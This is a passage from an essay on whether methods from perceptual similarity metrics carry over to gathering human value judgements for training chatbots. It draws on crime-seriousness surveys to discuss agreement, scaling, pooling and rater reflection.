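Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) reply in *A Core of Agreement* that this method leaves out the things people argue about. Americans agree that murder is wrong but are divided over whether a battered woman who kills her sleeping husband is a murderer. They agree that theft is wrong but not on whether friends may share digital copies of songs. The paper also cites work by Mark Alicke suggesting that people's norms influence what they perceive as the cause of a harm, or as intentional. If so, asking raters only for the facts of a contested case won't remove the disagreement about values.

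By this stage the two sides mostly agreed about the data. Robinson and colleagues showed that agreement on general principles carries over to individual cases, which is useful for writing test items. But the critics are right that we can infer little from this about contested cases, and users are more likely to ask a chatbot about those than about questions most people agree on, such as whether murder is worse than shoplifting.

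A W of 0.95 is also compatible with a lot of disagreement about similar cases. Suppose the 24 descriptions fall into four groups of six, and everyone agrees on the order of the groups, but each person ranks the descriptions within a group at random. With many raters, W would still be about 0.94, although agreement would be at chance on 60 of the 276 pairs. The actual participants may have agreed about similar cases too, but we can't tell from W alone.

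In *Types of Consensus in Public Evaluations of Crime* (1984), the criminologist Terance Miethe found signs of this problem in ratings of 140 offences by 125 white and 75 black residents of Baltimore. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.897 across all the offences but only 0.667 across the 26 property offences. In another study, which compared adult and juvenile offenders, the correlation fell from 0.962 to 0.59 when he left out the assaults. The range of offences doesn't explain all the agreement, though, because the correlation in Baltimore was above 0.93 within violent crimes and within white-collar crimes.

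### How much worse one offence is

People can agree perfectly on the order of offences and still disagree about how far apart they are. Jones and colleagues distinguish the most severe punishment that a society allows from the order of offenders below that limit, and their evidence of agreement is about the order. In Miethe's data, for example, Black and white residents put victimless crimes such as prostitution in much the same order, but white residents rated them about a point lower on a nine-point scale.

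The sizes of the gaps between scores affect decisions whenever there is risk. Suppose a chatbot can give either a reply with a 10% chance of causing a severe harm or one that will certainly cause a mild harm. If the severe harm scores 100, the expected harm of the risky reply is 10. The other reply is the better choice if the mild harm scores 5 and the worse choice if it scores 20, although the severe harm ranks above the mild one in both cases.

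Asking people for numbers doesn't reliably supply the missing information. Pease and colleagues examined scores from eight countries for an assault that causes death, expressed as multiples of the score for a one-dollar theft. The scores ranged from 8 in Taiwan to 117 in the Belgian Congo, with 26 in the United States. But people in some countries may simply have used a wider range of numbers. Dividing by the theft score also treats the theft as equally serious in every country. If people in two countries rate the assault at 1,000, but rate the theft at 10 in one country and 20 in the other, the assault scores 100 in the first country and 50 in the second.

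Stevens had tentatively suggested that differences in how people use numbers are noise. Pease and colleagues reply that his experience came from groups within one culture, so it doesn't show that the noise averages out between countries. When they rescaled each country's scores by their spread around the median, the fatal assault scored between 5.2 and 5.4 in Taiwan, Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico. It scored higher in the other four countries, and the Belgian Congo still stood out at 12.8. Pease and colleagues suggest that comparing ranks may be the least contentious approach.

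A developer also cannot safely add the scores. In the 1977 survey, a bomb that kills 20 people scored 72.1 and a bomb that kills one person scored 43.9. The order is as expected, but the scores for two bombs that each kill one person add up to 87.8, which would make them worse than one bomb that kills 20. In a separate test by Pease and colleagues, only 32% of people judged committing an offence twice to be twice as serious as committing it once.

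Some scores were in the wrong order. A bomb that injures 20 people scored 30.5, slightly less than the 33.0 for a bomb that injures one. The Bureau of Justice Statistics suggests this may have happened because nobody rated all 204 offences, so some people saw only one of the two. Asking raters to compare the two bombs directly would probably have prevented the mistake, which is an argument for paired comparisons when the order matters.

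### Arguments for using the same methods

The first argument is mathematical, since Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model contain no physical quantities. Thurstone's predictions of how students would judge crimes were also about as accurate as a sample of 266 allowed. A developer can rely on such a fit to predict choices, but needs a further argument for using it to improve a chatbot's behaviour.

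A second reason is that people widely agree about clear cases, and this agreement may extend further than political arguments suggest. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale asked people in the UK and the US to compare moral violations. Liberals and conservatives relied on very similar considerations in these comparisons, although they give different answers when they rate abstract principles such as loyalty or fairness.

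This supports asking about specific cases instead of principles. It doesn't guarantee agreement on any case, since people who care about the same things can still weigh them differently when those things conflict. Clear cases are most useful as hidden checks on raters and as a minimum standard for the trained model. A reward model that scores an obviously cruel reply above a kind one has a fault, even if people disagree about harder cases.

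The third argument is that existing models may need only slight adjustment. LPIPS and DreamSim worked because networks trained for other purposes already responded to much of what people notice in images. Language models learn from a lot of human writing, which is full of praise, blame and advice, so their features may already separate cruelty from kindness. A modest number of judgements might then be enough to weight those features.

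The evidence for this is indirect. Eldagla and colleagues improved predictions by fitting shared weights to new raters, but started from a reward model already trained on preferences. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. Features learned from human writing may also carry its prejudices. New weights can reduce a prejudiced feature's influence only if the training judgements include cases that expose it. New weights also can't separate two ideas that the network always represents together.

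### Arguments against

People revise their values when they think about them, while perception mostly resists argument. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after the viewer has measured them. In a moral case described by Robinson and colleagues, a gunman's target survives because he happens to bend down to tie a shoe. Most people think that murder deserves more punishment than attempted murder, but every year some law students decide that luck shouldn't affect the sentence, and a quick vote would miss that change of mind.

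The best reply is that this objection applies to quick answers, not to comparisons. A developer can give raters the main arguments on each side, wait a few days and ask them to choose again. Braman and colleagues agree that conscious reflection can override a moral intuition, though they add that it is hard to prompt. Reflection can also make people better at defending what they already believed, so it would be sensible to collect both sets of answers and look at the reasons people give for changing before treating the later answers as better.

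Another objection is that people may agree about values and all be wrong. This problem doesn't arise for a metric meant to predict how images look, because a shared illusion is part of what it should predict. Miethe notes that it is unclear whether people agree about crimes because they view the acts the same way or because they know how severely the law treats them. In the 1977 survey, a consensual homosexual act scored 1.3, slightly more than stealing a dollar. Many people would now call that judgement a moral mistake, and surveying more people in 1977 would have measured it more precisely without correcting it.

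This problem affects every method that relies on human judgement, including expert committees, so it isn't a reason to prefer a committee. Comparisons can help to find possible errors. In the same survey, a man fatally stabbing his wife scored 39.2, while a woman fatally stabbing her husband scored 27.9. Some people would defend the difference, perhaps because they assume that the woman was less able to protect herself. Others would be embarrassed by it. A developer can show raters both cases together and ask whether the difference is justified, although this won't expose an error that people make consistently.

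People affected by a decision may also have a claim to be heard, even if someone can predict what they would say. Even an opinion poll that predicted an election almost perfectly wouldn't be an acceptable substitute for it. Perceptual metrics don't raise this problem, because if ten viewers' answers predict how a compressed photograph looks to everyone, the people who weren't asked lose nothing.

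One reply is that a website can't hold a vote on every comment, and a model that predicts many groups' views may serve them better than a moderator who has never met them. This is a good argument for using predictions in routine decisions. It is a weaker argument for using them to decide which rules to apply or whose views to count, because the people affected can vote on those questions directly. They should also be able to appeal to a person when the model decides against them.

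The last objection is that a trained system can change the judgements that developers later train it on. Suppose 55% of users prefer chatty replies, so a developer trains a chatbot to be chatty with everyone. If a tenth of the remaining users get used to chatty replies each year and come to prefer them, 84% of users will prefer them after ten years. A new survey would then find strong agreement, but the chatbot would have produced most of it.

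Viewers can also get used to a visual style, but the effect is probably greater for values, because chatbots discuss values with people and give reasons. Robinson and colleagues argue that views are easiest to change where people already disagree. If they are right, a chatbot would have little effect on opinions about murder and a much larger one on the contested questions where its developers most need independent answers.

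Laws, teachers and novels change people's values too, and we don't usually object if they do it by giving good reasons, so influence alone doesn't make later judgements worthless. The developer should keep the original answers, repeat some of the questions each year, and compare heavy users with people who rarely use the system. Ideally, the developer would randomly assign who uses it, because people who choose to talk to a chatbot every day may have had different views from the start.

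### When each method transfers

Forced choice can be used for value judgements if the developer needs only the order of two options and if raters with no preference divide evenly between them. To test the second condition, the developer can have one group of raters compare pairs of replies with a tie option and another group compare the same pairs without one. If, for example, the second group chooses the longer reply in 62% of the pairs that the first group often called ties, raters are often deciding by length, and a tie option is safer.

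Pooling everyone's answers into one score is reasonable when different groups put the options in the same order, even if one group is harsher overall. The developer should check the order separately for each kind of question, because the correlation of 0.897 in Miethe's data would have hidden the much weaker agreement on property offences. If the groups disagree on the order, pooling requires the developer to decide that one policy must apply to everyone and that a pooled vote is a fair way to choose it.

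A human ceiling works as a benchmark for a single score only if raters disagree mainly because their own answers vary from one time to the next. Suppose 60% of raters always choose reply A and 40% always choose reply B. The ceiling, which is the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree, is 52%, but a model that always chooses A is right 60% of the time, and a model that has learned each rater's preference is right every time. For values, the developer should also report how often raters repeat their own answers. A model that reaches either the ceiling or this repeat rate predicts these raters well, but it may also have learned their shared mistakes.

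Measuring a threshold requires a difference that researchers can vary in small, measurable steps, and a tie has to mean the same thing at every step. The value of a stolen item meets the first requirement. A researcher could raise the value of the item taken in one of two thefts until half of the raters stop calling the thefts equally serious, and another laboratory could repeat the measurement in the same currency. No such steps connect theft to libel, or an honest reply to a kind one. Developers can still record ties in those cases but shouldn't convert them into a fixed gap in score.

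Feature calibration transfers when the model's features already distinguish what the question is about and the question stays the same. A developer can test the first condition with pairs of cases that differ in one respect, using principles that nearly everyone accepts. For example, the score for wrongdoing should rise when a reckless injury becomes a deliberate one, or when a thief takes something more valuable. If it doesn't, reweighting the features may not be enough, and the developer should try deeper changes to the network.

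A model that passes still needs testing on contested cases, like the theft of the ashes, with answers from the groups who disagree about them. A single calibration is too simple if the weights that work for one group fail for another, or if the weights for honesty fail on questions about kindness. A single calibration was also too simple for the different aspects of similarity that TPIPS measures.
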